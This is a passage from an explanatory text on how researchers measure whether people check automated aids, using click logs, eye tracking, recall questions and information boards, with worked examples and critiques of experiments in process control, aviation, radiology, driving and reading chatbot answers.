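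Completeness scores near the ceiling can still reveal a decline. If students had begun to skip necessary readings over the two hours, completeness would have fallen, so its stability suggests that they did not. To see differences among careful people, a researcher can use faults that take more work to verify, or report, alongside the average, how many diagnoses each person checked completely.

The training and testing in these experiments give good reason to expect high scores. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students learned the system and the faults in a session of four and a half hours, and all passed a test on what they had learned. Reichenbach and colleagues accepted only students who passed a 45-minute practical test on a separate day. Participants therefore knew which readings to open. Many people who use an aid at work have never had to do its job by hand, and some could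 not list the necessary readings.

The instruction to check AFIRA's diagnoses probably raised the scores too, so the scores probably measure obedience in part. People who weren't told to check might do so much less. But instructions do not guarantee a high score. Bahner and colleagues gave a similar warning, and the students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened only about half of the relevant readings.

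The use of student participants is a less serious limitation than the experiments' short duration. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in experts as well as beginners and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. But Manzey and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, the effects of experience with an aid usually develop over months and years, while their students had a few hours. So although twenty correct diagnoses in a row may not change how a person checks, the experiments can't show the effect of two thousand.

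These conditions affect each group's score more than they affect the difference between groups. The students with and without an early failure had the same training and the same warning, so neither the training nor the warning can explain why one group opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and the other 92.0%. The gap could well be larger among people who haven't been told to check, since their scores would be further from 100%.

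## What gaze shows about monitoring

Clicks show which readings people checked only if the readings are hidden until someone clicks to see them. The gauges in a cockpit are always visible, so researchers have to record where a pilot's eyes point to find out whether the pilot scans them.

### From camera images to fixations

An eye tracker films a person's eyes and estimates which point on the screen they are looking at. Before the session, the person looks at a series of known points so that the software can match eye positions to places on the screen. The tracker then records gaze samples, each with a time and two screen coordinates. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, used a tracker that took 120 samples a second, or 216,000 in a half-hour session.

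Eyes pause on one spot, then jump to another. People take in very little during the jumps, called saccades, so software usually groups the gaze samples into fixations, the pauses between jumps. In Onnasch and colleagues' experiment, samples counted as a fixation if they stayed within 100 pixels of each other for at least 80 milliseconds, or about ten samples in a row. A longer minimum would have produced fewer fixations from the same recording, so fixation counts from two studies are comparable only if both used similar rules.

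Researchers also divide the display into areas of interest, ideally before they see any data. Onnasch and colleagues drew three, one around each task on the screen. The software then assigns each fixation to the area it falls in. If one area contains four gauges, a look at a normal gauge counts the same as a look at the abnormal one next to it.

### Six measures from twenty seconds of gaze

Suppose Karin is using the flight simulation that Parasuraman and colleagues used in 1993. She steers, manages the fuel and watches four engine gauges. Eight seconds into the record, the pointer on the third gauge jumps to an abnormal value, where it will stay for ten seconds unless she resets it. No alarm comes on. The table shows where she looks but omits the brief jumps between fixations.

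| Seconds | Where Karin looks | Fixations |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | steering | 10 |
| 5–6 | gauges 1, 2 and 4 | 3 |
| 6–10 | steering | 8 |
| 10–12 | keyboard (outside all areas) | – |
| 12–14 | fuel | 5 |
| 14–17 | steering | 6 |
| 17–18 | gauges 1, 2 (twice) and 4 | 4 |
| 18–20 | steering | 4 |

This record is enough to compute six common measures for the gauges.

| Measure | Question it answers | Karin's result |
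|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | How often did her eyes come to rest there? | 7 of 40 fixations (17.5%) |
| Share of dwell time | How much of the time did she spend looking there? | 2 of 20 seconds (10%) |
| Interval between looks | How long did she take to come back? | 17 − 5 = 12 seconds |
| Time to first fixation | How soon after the failure did she look? | 17 − 8 = 9 seconds |
| Transitions | Where did she look before and after? | from steering and back to steering, both times |
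| Coverage | How many of the items did she look at? | 3 of 4 gauges (75%) |

Karin looks at the gauges in short fixations, so they have a larger share of her fixations than of her time. Their share of her dwell time also depends on what the researcher divides by. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe the usual measure in aviation research as a percentage of total task time, which gives 10%. Onnasch and colleagues divide by the time spent on the three areas, which leaves out Karin's two seconds at the keyboard and gives 11%. The two figures would differ much more for someone who types a lot.

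Neither figure shows when she looked. If Karin had looked at the gauges from second 5 to second 6 and again from second 7 to second 8, her dwell time would have been the same, but both looks would have come before the failure. The interval between looks is more useful here, and researchers can compare it directly with a checking standard. Bagheri and Jamieson's model called for a look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds. Karin takes nearly three times as long, although a single interval is too little evidence to call anyone complacent. (Mumaw and Billman measure the gap from the end of one look to the start of the next, which is 11 seconds in this case.)

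Judging by her time to first fixation, she got there with one second left to reset the gauge. Coverage shows that she never looked at the third gauge. A researcher who had drawn one area around all four gauges would have recorded a timely look at the failure.

Karin could still have noticed the pointer out of the corner of her eye. Mumaw and Billman note that pilots pick up useful information from peripheral vision, especially when something moves, and that they often then look at it directly. So a missing fixation is weaker evidence that someone didn't see an item than a missing click in AutoCAMS, where an unopened reading isn't on the screen. It is weaker for a jumping pointer, which people can notice without looking straight at it, than for a four-digit number, which they can hardly read that way.

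Transitions matter most when a check involves comparing two things. If Karin's eyes go back and forth between a diagnosis and a flow reading, she is probably comparing them. Researchers have also looked for whole sequences that mark a good scan, with limited success. Mumaw and Billman note in the published version of their paper that only a few scan patterns have any validation, and those cover a few parameters on a pilot's main display. So a pilot who scans in an unusual order is not necessarily monitoring badly.

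### Watching an alarm that misses failures

Onnasch and colleagues followed Moray and Inagaki's advice to look first at how people distribute their attention. They randomly assigned 65 engineering students to five groups of 13. The students worked on a newer version of the same flight simulation for three ten-minute blocks, each with 16 engine failures.

Four of the groups had an alarm, a red light that came on above the gauges when it detected a failure. The student then had to find the affected gauge and reset it. The alarm never came on without a failure, but it missed some, and its reliability ranged from 68.75% to 93.75%. The students knew it wasn't perfect but not how often it would miss a failure. The fifth group had no alarm.

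*Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, a shorter account of the same experiment by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, gives the percentage of unannounced failures that the students caught by themselves. The counts in the table follow from these percentages and the number of students in each group. The students rated the alarm's reliability after the second block.

| Alarm reliability | Failures the alarm missed per block | Students' average rating of its reliability | Unannounced failures the students caught |
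|---|---|---|---|
| 93.75% | 1 | 87% | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| 87.5% | 2 | 80% | 45 of 78 (58%) |
| 75% | 4 | 72% | 110 of 156 (71%) |
| 68.75% | 5 | 67% | 146 of 195 (75%) |
| no alarm | – | – | 457 of 624 (73%) |

Students with the two most reliable alarms spent the smallest share of their looking time on the gauges. Students with the 75% alarm spent somewhat more, and in all three groups the share stayed about the same from block to block. The share rose considerably over the half hour among students with the worst alarm and students with no alarm. By the end, students with the worst alarm, which still caught more than two thirds of the failures, were watching the gauges about as much as students with no alarm. The two groups also caught about the same percentage of the failures that no alarm had announced.

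This extra watching seems to have made steering less accurate. The group with the worst alarm steered most accurately at first, with an average error of 117.6, compared with 131.8 to 144.6 in the other groups. Its error then rose to 126.9, while the other groups' errors fell. In the last block, all five groups had average errors between 124.6 and 129.6.

Onnasch and colleagues also report that students who looked more at the gauges looked less at the steering display. But the three gaze shares add up to 100%, so when one rises, at least one of the others must fall. The steering errors are better evidence that the extra watching made students steer worse, because the errors could have stayed the same.

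The measured effect of an alarm's reliability on gaze can depend on how researchers divide up the record. Onnasch and colleagues separated the periods when the red light was on from those when it was off. All groups spent more of their time on the gauges when the light was on, and the alarm's reliability had a visible effect only when it was off. This makes sense, because an alarm that never comes on without a failure deserves the same response however many failures it misses. The more reliable alarms also came on more often, 15 times per block compared with 11, which would have raised the time those groups spent on the gauges. An average over the whole session therefore understates how much less students with those alarms looked at the gauges while the light was off.

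The other comparison is between time spent looking and number of fixations. According to the shorter account, the gauges' share of all fixations rose from 30% in the first two blocks to 34% in the third, with no significant difference between the groups. A researcher who counted only fixations might have concluded that students watch an unreliable alarm no differently from a reliable one. Both results can be true if students with poor alarms looked at the gauges for longer each time, but not more often.

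These numbers also make the misses harder to explain. If students spent 30% of their time on the gauges, in looks of one second each, they would look back about every 3.3 seconds, too often for a ten-second failure to fit between two looks. But the group without an alarm missed 27% of the failures. Perhaps these students sometimes looked away for much longer, or looked at the wrong gauges, as Karin did. They may also have looked at the right gauge without noticing that the pointer had shifted by two units, since it fluctuates constantly. With one area of interest around all four gauges, the data can't distinguish between the last two explanations.

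The students' average of 30% to 34% of fixations also does not look like neglect. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, a one-second look every 4.3 seconds takes up about 23% of a person's time. The comparison is loose because the model assumed automation without a warning light, and a share of fixations isn't the same as a share of time.

### Trust, workload or efficient looking

People who spend little time looking at the raw data may trust the aid, but they may also be too busy with other tasks or need only a brief look to get the information.

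Trust is the hardest of these to establish. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes it as something researchers have to infer because they cannot observe it directly. In the model they adopt, trust is an attitude, and behavior also depends on how much risk a person sees in the situation. Someone who trusts an alarm might still watch the gauges because a missed failure would be disastrous, while someone who distrusts it might not bother in a simulation, where a gauge going wrong has little consequence.

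Workload can change a person's gaze even when their opinion of the aid stays the same. Ellis and Schnell compared pilots in fully automated, guided and manual flight. They used the length of saccades, the eyes' quick jumps between points, as an indirect measure of workload and found that saccades were longer on average in fully automated flight. Mumaw and Billman add that stress narrows attention to what is central to the current task, and that fatigue can have similar effects. A pilot in difficulty may therefore stop looking at the engine gauges without having thought about how reliable the automation is.

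Mumaw and Billman cite suggestions that short fixations may be a sign of expertise, because skilled pilots extract information faster. But less time on an instrument can also be a sign of inexperience. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Pilots’ visual scanning behaviors during an instrument landing system approach*, found that after turning off the autopilot, less expert pilots made more fixations than experts but spent less time looking at the airspeed. A researcher might mistake the extra fixations for attentiveness and the shorter time on the airspeed for efficiency.

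The most useful control is a group that does the same tasks on the same display without the aid. If this group spends more time on the raw data, the other tasks evidently leave time for it, and workload alone cannot explain why people with the aid look less. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group is quicker at reading gauges. Aided people might still time their looks better, so the researcher also needs some failures that the aid does not flag. If aided people look less but catch as many of these failures as the unaided group, they are looking efficiently, whereas if they catch fewer, they have left some of their monitoring to the aid.

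Keeping the aid but removing the competing tasks tests the effect of workload more directly. If people then watch the gauges closely, workload was at least part of the reason they looked away before. Trust could still have played a part, because people who are short of time have to neglect something, and they may well choose the task they think the automation is handling.

Onnasch and colleagues included both an unaided group and failures that the alarm did not announce. Students without an alarm came to watch the gauges more than those with the best alarms, so the steering and fuel tasks did not prevent closer monitoring. The unaided students also caught 73% of failures, while the group with the best alarm caught 51% of the unannounced ones (20 out of 39). A rough 95% confidence interval for the 51% is 36% to 66%, which is below 73% and would suggest that students with the best alarm had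 left some of the monitoring to it and weren't just looking more efficiently. But that interval treats the failures as independent, although each student contributed three, and the differences among the four alarm groups were not statistically significant. I would not put much weight on this result without more failures.

Even if the students did rely on the alarm, they don't seem to have done so because they overestimated it. Students with the 93.75% reliable alarm rated its reliability at 87% on average. They expected it to miss about twice as many failures as it did, and they still looked less than the unaided group. The students and the alarm together detected 95.8% of failures, while the unaided group detected 73.2%. Catching the last few failures may not have been worth the time taken from steering.

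High dwell time doesn't guarantee good monitoring either. Onnasch and colleagues summarise an experiment by Wickens and colleagues (2005) in which people controlled a simulated drone while an alarm supported one of their other tasks. The alarm missed 40% of events. People with the alarm looked at the supported task more than people without it, but performed worse on it.

### Did the pilot look after the mode changed?

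Share of dwell time works reasonably well for gauges that need regular attention. It is much less useful for a small text label that needs one glance at the right moment. Airliners have many such labels because their autopilots work in different modes and often display the current mode as an abbreviation. For instance, when the system that controls engine thrust switches to a mode called HOLD, it stops managing the aircraft's speed. The important measure for these labels is whether the pilot looked at the label after it changed. Mumaw and Billman call such a look an event-triggered fixation.

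Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the gaze of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight in which the experimenters created problems with the automation. In general, the pilots monitored basic flight parameters much more than the displays that showed how the automation was set up.

In one of these problems, the experimenters put the autopilot into VNAV ALT mode while the aircraft was cruising. This mode keeps the aircraft at its altitude past the point where it should begin to descend. Four of the 20 pilots made sure the autopilot was in the correct mode, VNAV PTH, before that point. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the label that showed the wrong mode but did nothing about it.

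Without the eye tracker, all 16 pilots would have counted as monitoring failures. The gaze record suggests that seven never looked at the label. The other nine looked, but they may not have taken in what it said or known what the mode would do. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised. Sarter and colleagues also questioned pilots about how the modes behave, to see whether they understood enough to act on what they saw. A more conspicuous label might help the seven who did not look, and better training on the modes might help those who looked without understanding.

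For this reason, Mumaw and Billman want researchers to combine gaze with other evidence. A researcher can ask pilots to say aloud what they notice, or briefly hide the display and ask for the current airspeed. They suggest that the best evidence may be an appropriate control action, since a pilot who corrects the mode has probably seen it, understood it and worked out the consequences. But this evidence exists only when something needs correcting, whereas gaze can also be recorded during the many hours when the automation is in the right mode.

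### Marked images and generated text

In a cockpit, the aid's messages and the raw data usually appear in different parts of the display, so gaze at each can be measured with separate areas of interest. This is harder when software marks suspicious spots on a medical image, because each mark sits on top of the data it refers to. A single viewing time for the whole image would combine time spent verifying the marked spots, which may prevent commission errors, with time spent searching the rest of the image for anything the software missed, which may prevent omission errors.

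Coverage is the natural measure of the search for unmarked spots, but it can mislead if a researcher reads it as a measure of accuracy. Suppose a radiologist looks at 60% of an image when there are no marks and 45% when there are. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that tumours are equally likely to be anywhere, and that the radiologist finds every tumour in the part they look at and none elsewhere. Without marks, they find 60% of tumours. Now suppose the software marks 80% of tumours and the radiologist accepts every one of those marks. They also find 45% of the remaining 20%, for a total of

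0.80 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 89%

The radiologist is now much more accurate overall but less likely to catch a tumour the software misses, with the chance falling from 60% to 45%. To show both effects, a study has to report accuracy separately for marked and unmarked tumours and include a condition in which radiologists read comparable images without marks. Real radiologists know where tumours tend to occur and can notice some of them in peripheral vision, so lower coverage may reduce their detection rate less than in this example.

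With generated text, the raw data may not be on the screen. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded how 59 online workers read answers from four language models. The workers chose Wikipedia topics that the researchers expected them to have heard of but not to know well, and asked at least three questions about each. About every tenth of a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the worker's webcam to estimate which character of the answer they were looking at. In 695 of the 1,336 tasks, workers saw two answers side by side and were asked which one they preferred.

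On average, people paid most attention to the early part of an answer. They finished short answers quickly and reread them, but spent longer on the beginning of long answers and moved through them more slowly. Individual reading paths were much less orderly than these averages. Some people read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and reread earlier parts, and some barely read the answer at all.

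Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which of the two answers a person would prefer. Models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model that also used gaze and mouse features reached 64%. This figure is probably a little too high, because they chose the 50 most useful features using the whole dataset, including the preferences they later tested the model on. With all the features, accuracy was 61%.

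Mouse data contributed more to the model's accuracy than gaze data. Accuracy fell from 64% to 61% without the mouse data and to 63% without the gaze data. Mouse and gaze positions were strongly correlated for medium and long answers, since people had to move the mouse to the text box to scroll. For short answers the correlation was weak, and the model relied more on gaze.

Several of the most useful features measured time, and Chang and colleagues explain this by saying that people tend to spend more time on answers they like. They also found that people who read further into an answer were more likely to prefer it. This makes dwell time a problematic measure of checking. A user who spends 40 seconds on a chatbot's answer may be examining it critically or may simply be enjoying it, in which case the long dwell time would be a sign of acceptance.

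The study was not designed to detect checking. The answers came from widely used models and, as Chang and colleagues note, usually contained no errors obvious to someone unfamiliar with the topic. Readers could compare an answer with the one beside it or with what they already knew, but the task gave them no source to consult. People who barely read an answer can't have verified much of it, and even those who read every word may not have verified any. To record verification by gaze, a researcher would have to display the cited document next to the answer, draw an area of interest around each, and see whether readers look from a claim to the passage meant to support it.

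## Looking at the evidence without noticing what it says

Clicks and fixations don't show whether a person took in a reading. To find out, researchers have made an aid give wrong advice and then worked out why each person who followed it did so.

Suppose AFIRA reports a fault that would leave the nitrogen flow normal, but the flow is much too low. Jonas confirms the diagnosis without opening the flow reading. Karin opens every necessary reading, including the flow, and also confirms the diagnosis. When the experimenter asks her a moment later what the flow was, she says it was normal. A third student, Mira, opens the same readings and reports that the flow was low, but she confirmed the diagnosis because she thought AFIRA was more likely to be right than she was.

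Reichenbach and colleagues distinguish these three routes to a commission error:

- Incomplete checking: the person accepts the diagnosis without opening all the necessary readings.
- Complete checking without awareness: the person opens all of them but cannot report what they showed.
- Discounting: the person opens all of them, can report the contradiction, and follows the aid anyway.

A log is enough to distinguish Jonas from Karin and Mira. To tell Karin and Mira apart, the researcher also has to ask them what they saw, before they forget it. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They then asked the student which diagnosis AFIRA had proposed, which readings the student had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to each other.

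The three students need different help. An interface that made people open every necessary reading before confirming would change what Jonas does, but Karin and Mira already open them all.

### Eleven complete checks that failed

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 18 had checked it incompletely. The other 11 had opened all the information needed to tell that AFIRA was wrong, so their sampling completeness on that fault was 100%.

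Nobody asked these students what they had seen, so we can't tell from the log whether they were like Karin or like Mira. As indirect evidence, Manzey and colleagues compared the average time students spent on each reading they opened. On the final fault, students who caught the error spent significantly longer per reading than students who missed it. The two groups had not differed in the earlier blocks, when AFIRA was right. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while the others kept their usual pace.

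Manzey and colleagues infer that the students who kept their usual pace had not noticed the contradiction. Someone who sees that a reading contradicts the aid normally needs a moment to decide which to believe, so students who noticed the contradiction and dismissed it should have slowed down. This inference is plausible but indirect, since a student who strongly trusted AFIRA could have dismissed a low reading in a second. The comparison also groups together everyone who went wrong, including the seven who had skipped readings.

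The extra time probably came from noticing the contradiction, so the result does not show that reading more slowly prevents errors. If habitually slow readers were better at catching errors, the groups should have differed in the earlier blocks too.

Some of the 11 may have misunderstood the readings. Manzey and colleagues think this unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted AFIRA. Thirteen of the students without an aid identified the fault, which supports this view. But those students had by then worked through 24 faults by hand, whereas the aided students had worked through only six by hand since their training, in an opening block without AFIRA. In that block, the three aided groups sent the right repair order first time for 81% to 86% of faults. At that rate, six or seven of the 42 would have got the final fault wrong without any influence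 from AFIRA. Lack of skill could therefore explain some of the 18 errors, but probably not most.

### What the students remembered

The experiment with 88 students added the missing questions. Its four groups of 22 differed in whether AFIRA gave a wrong diagnosis at the start and in how many correct diagnoses followed before the final failure.

| Wrong diagnosis at the start | Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis |
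|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 |

Students who had seen the early failure made significantly fewer errors (2 of 44, compared with 9 of 44). The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference.

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything. Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. One knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA but followed it anyway and could give no clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

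Four of the five students who checked completely and still went wrong failed the recall questions, compared with four of the 77 who caught the error. If recall had nothing to do with catching the error, a split this uneven would occur about once in 5,000 experiments, so the link is unlikely to be chance, even with so few errors. But five people are too few to estimate what share of such errors come without awareness. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 28% to 99%.

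Failure on the recall questions is harder to interpret. Students who rejected the diagnosis had found a conflict, and a surprising reading is easier to remember than one that seemed unremarkable. Karin might have read the flow correctly, missed its significance and forgotten the number within seconds.

Three of the four students wrongly said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which is what they would have seen if AFIRA had been right. They may have expected a normal value and barely looked at the real one. They may also have reconstructed the reading afterwards from the diagnosis they had just accepted, or been reluctant to admit that they had ignored a contradiction. The fourth student could not recall a critical relation between two readings, perhaps because he did not know that it mattered rather than because he was inattentive.

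Another control group could test whether forgetting explains the four failures. The experimenter would stop some students after a correct diagnosis and ask them the same questions. Their answers would show how much people normally forget after checking readings that contain nothing surprising. If they remembered nearly everything, ordinary forgetting would be a poor explanation for the failures.

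### The same search, fewer defects

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, recorded visual search in more detail than AutoCAMS click logs allow. They had 42 students look for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Each picture was blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of the board a student had brought into focus.

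One group worked alone. The other group believed that an industrial robot had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. In the first three blocks of 80 pictures, the marks covered every defect. In the last block, five of the 24 defects had no mark.

Both groups searched nearly all of each board, averaging between 87.5% and 92.0% across groups and blocks. Their search times were also similar, falling from about 19 seconds per picture to about 11. But students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of the five critical defects (85%), while students with the robot found 3.30 (66%). Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot kept moving the mouse over the board but paid less attention to what it uncovered. Both groups said they had put a lot of effort into the search, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the difference either.

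The small differences in coverage are unlikely to explain the gap. If defects were equally likely to be anywhere on a board, a group that uncovered 4.5 percentage points less of it would miss about 4.5 points more of the defects, but the gap was 19 points. However, average coverage doesn't show whether a student uncovered the five unmarked defects. Total search time doesn't show how long students spent on the unmarked areas either, because those with the robot may have spent more of their time on the marked spots and less on the rest. The mouse record could help settle this if the researchers checked, for each missed defect, whether the square had passed over it and for how long.

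The evidence for a difference in detection is also weaker than it looks. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of .029, which appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about .07, above the usual .05 threshold. Their tests of coverage and search time also leave out the last block, the only one in which the robot missed anything. The results are consistent with looking without noticing, but the experiment had no recall questions, so it can't confirm that this happened.

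### What a fixation leaves open

Unlike a record of clicks, an eye tracker can show that Karin's eyes rested on the flow reading. Mumaw and Billman argue that looking at a reading isn't enough to establish awareness of it, because the person's attention may be elsewhere. Pilots' minds wander during long periods of monitoring, and a pilot may be working out a complicated radio message while looking at a display.

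People can miss something in plain view while concentrating on a task. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment by Simons and Chabris in which almost half the viewers following part of the action in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Mumaw and Billman see the same danger in routine checks, where a pilot expects a particular value. Before the crash of Spanair flight 5022, a visual check of the flaps did not reveal that they were in the wrong position for take-off.

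A pilot may notice a value without understanding what it implies. This may explain why the nine Boeing 747 pilots looked at the wrong autopilot mode and did nothing. Mumaw and Billman therefore want researchers to find out whether performance broke down at fixation, awareness, understanding, predicting what will happen next, or acting on that prediction. The pilots' eye-movement data cover only fixation.

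This argument may apply less strongly to brief checks. Mumaw and Billman report that pilots can suppress mind-wandering when they expect a short, important period of monitoring, so a fixation during a brief check may be better evidence of attention than one during an hour of watching gauges. Still, the students in the life-support simulation seem to have missed contradictions during short checks prompted by an alarm.

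### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail on two of them, in which 76 people supervised a car that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a safety driver in the back seat. The researchers told participants beforehand that the system had limitations, that they might have to intervene for objects in the lane, and that they could steer or brake at any time. The car reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too often or for too long.

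Participants followed another car for half an hour. It then suddenly left the lane, revealing a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag about 60 metres ahead. At a maximum speed of 70 km/h, participants had about three seconds to avoid the object. Their own car neither braked nor warned them.

Victor and colleagues reported that 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. Pipkorn and colleagues found that all but one of the 76 looked ahead throughout the last two seconds, so gaze at that point could hardly distinguish the drivers who crashed from those who didn't. They coded glances from video and counted any look through the windscreen in the direction of travel, which is less precise than a fixation on the object. Having to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help the drivers either. Nine of the 30 who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

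Most of these drivers had probably noticed the object, which had been briefly visible from the top of a hill about 11 seconds earlier. Those who crashed generally showed surprise later than the others, and about half of them started to steer, but too late. Afterwards, 95% of them said that they had expected the car to act. A driver who expects this sees no sign of trouble until the car fails to brake, and by then there is little time left. Victor and colleagues conclude that looking at the threat was not enough, and that the drivers needed to understand that they had to act.

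This differs from looking without noticing, although an eye tracker would record much the same thing in both cases. It is closer to discounting, except that the drivers may never have thought the object and the automation were in conflict. Their accounts may be unreliable, because a person who has just crashed has a reason to say they were relying on the car.

Gaze over the whole drive was more informative, showing a difference that the last few seconds did not. In an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour, and this pattern was associated with a higher risk of crashing.

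The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* also found a gap between looking and acting. Drivers supervising automated steering and speed control made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than when they drove by hand. The evidence that they were also slower to look at the hazard was much weaker, resting on an isolated result that the paper describes as a possible false positive.

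### Testing whether people noticed

Recall questions are the most direct test available, but they require many participants. Once people know they may be asked about the readings, they have a reason to memorise them, so each participant provides only one answer free of this influence. The experiment with 88 students produced five cases in which someone checked completely and still went wrong. At that rate, a researcher who wanted 50 such cases would have to train about 880 students to operate the simulation.

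Researchers can calculate time per reading from the log without interrupting anyone or relying on participants' memory or honesty. However, the groups differed only when the readings contradicted the aid. Time per reading during the 18 correct diagnoses didn't predict who would miss the error, so a supervisor could not use it to pick out inattentive operators in normal work. It also can't separate reading from thinking. A student who spends eight seconds on a number may be comparing it with the diagnosis or trying to remember what it means.

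On a display where everything is visible, researchers can look for a similar change in gaze. If Karin usually glances at the flow reading once, but looks back at it twice when it contradicts the aid, she has probably noticed something odd. Manzey and colleagues cite research by Schriver and colleagues (2008) in which experts paid more attention to cues relevant to a failure when one was present, and this extra attention was associated with more accurate decisions. Researchers have to compare similar trials for the same person, because some people always look longer than others.

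A change in gaze or timing is stronger evidence than the lack of one. If Karin looks back at the flow reading and then follows the aid anyway, inattention probably isn't the reason, and the researcher should ask whether she misunderstood the reading or discounted it. If her gaze doesn't change, she may have missed the contradiction, or seen it at once and dismissed it.

Both of these tests require a trial on which the aid is wrong, since otherwise there is no contradiction to react to. Recall questions also work when the aid is right, because an experimenter can ask after any diagnosis what the flow reading was. But remembering the number doesn't prove that Karin compared it with the diagnosis, especially if she had learned to expect the question.

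## Information boards, click logs and mouse movements

AutoCAMS hides its readings so that operators have to request them. In the 1970s, psychologists studying how people choose between products hid information in a similar way, because they could learn too little about how people made a choice from the choice alone. Their information board was a grid with a row for each option, such as a car, and a column for each attribute, such as price or fuel economy. Each fact was on a card in an envelope, and participants had to open the envelope to read it. Psychologists call this approach process tracing.

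John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson later put the board on a computer as Mouselab, and a successor, MouselabWEB, runs in a web browser. According to MouselabWEB's *Technical notes*, a box opens when the mouse pointer moves over it and closes when the pointer leaves, and the program records both times. MouselabWEB's *Monitoring information acquisition processes on the Web* reports that researchers have used the technology to study financial analysts, submarine commanders and consumers. Because the pointer can open a box while passing over it to reach another, researchers have to decide how brief an opening to ignore.

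*(Re)Visiting the Decision Factory*, a handbook chapter on the tool, gives two reasons for collecting such records. They help researchers compare rival theories, which may predict which items people open and in what order, and they help explain how individuals differ. The second reason matters more for research on automated aids, where people who search very differently often accept the same recommendation.

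### Five measures from a small board

Suppose Karin and Jonas each have to fill a job. An information board has a row for each of three applicants, A, B and C, and four boxes per row: degree, experience, language test and references. An AI recommends B, and both accept. Karin opens seven boxes before accepting.

| Opening | Box | Seconds open | Step from the previous box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, degree | 2 | – |
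| 2 | B, experience | 3 | same applicant |
| 3 | B, language test | 2 | same applicant |
| 4 | A, language test | 1 | same attribute |
| 5 | C, language test | 1 | same attribute |
| 6 | B, language test | 2 | same attribute |
| 7 | A, degree | 3 | neither |

Jonas opens B's four boxes from left to right, for 1.5 seconds each.

One common measure, often called the Payne index, contrasts search by option with search by attribute:

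search index = (steps within an option − steps within an attribute) / (steps within an option + steps within an attribute)

It runs from +1 for someone who only moves along the rows to −1 for someone who only moves along the columns. Steps that change both the applicant and the attribute, like Karin's last one, don't count.

| Measure | Karin | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Share of boxes opened | 6/12 = 50% | 4/12 = 33% |
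| Repeat openings | 1 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| Time per opening | 14/7 = 2 seconds | 6/4 = 1.5 seconds |
| Search index | (2 − 3)/(2 + 3) = −0.2 | (3 − 0)/(3 + 0) = +1 |
| Share of openings on the recommended applicant | 4/7 = 57% | 4/4 = 100% |

A person who clicked at random on this board would average (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2 on the index, not zero, because from any box, three others belong to the same applicant and two to the same attribute. Karin's −0.2 means that she compared applicants on the same attribute more often than someone clicking at random would.

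The direction of search limits which errors a person can find. Karin and Jonas both opened the box showing B's degree, so either could find out if B lacks a degree that the job requires. But neither can find out if the AI underrated C because it didn't recognise C's degree. Jonas looked only at B, so he could have learned that B was unsuitable but not that someone else was better.

The index alone wouldn't show this, because a person who read all of A's boxes, then all of B's, then all of C's would also score +1 after opening every box. The share of boxes opened also differs from sampling completeness, which counts only the boxes needed to verify the recommendation.

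### Hiding information changes how people look for it

The main objection to information boards is that they make checking take more time and effort. A person can read a number on an open display with a glance, but on a board they have to move the mouse, wait for the box to open and remember what it said after it closes. Suppose reading one item would save a second on average by preventing errors. If people check only when it saves more time than it takes, they would read the item with a half-second glance but skip it if the box took a second and a half to open and read. A researcher using a board would then record that people skip an item they would read on an ordinary screen.

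Evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. In *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, students repeatedly chose one of four mobile phones. In the second of two experiments, they made some choices with Mouselab and others from an open grid while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The students' searches and their descriptions of their strategies differed only slightly between the two methods.

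Van Raaij (1977) found larger differences in an earlier comparison. Twenty women chose among 13 brands of coffee by looking at real packages while he recorded their gaze. Four months later, they chose again using an information board. They looked at more than half of the information on the packages but opened only about a third of it on the board. They looked again at more than half of what they had read on the packages but never reopened anything on the board. Everyone saw the packages first, so some of the difference may come from having made the choice before.

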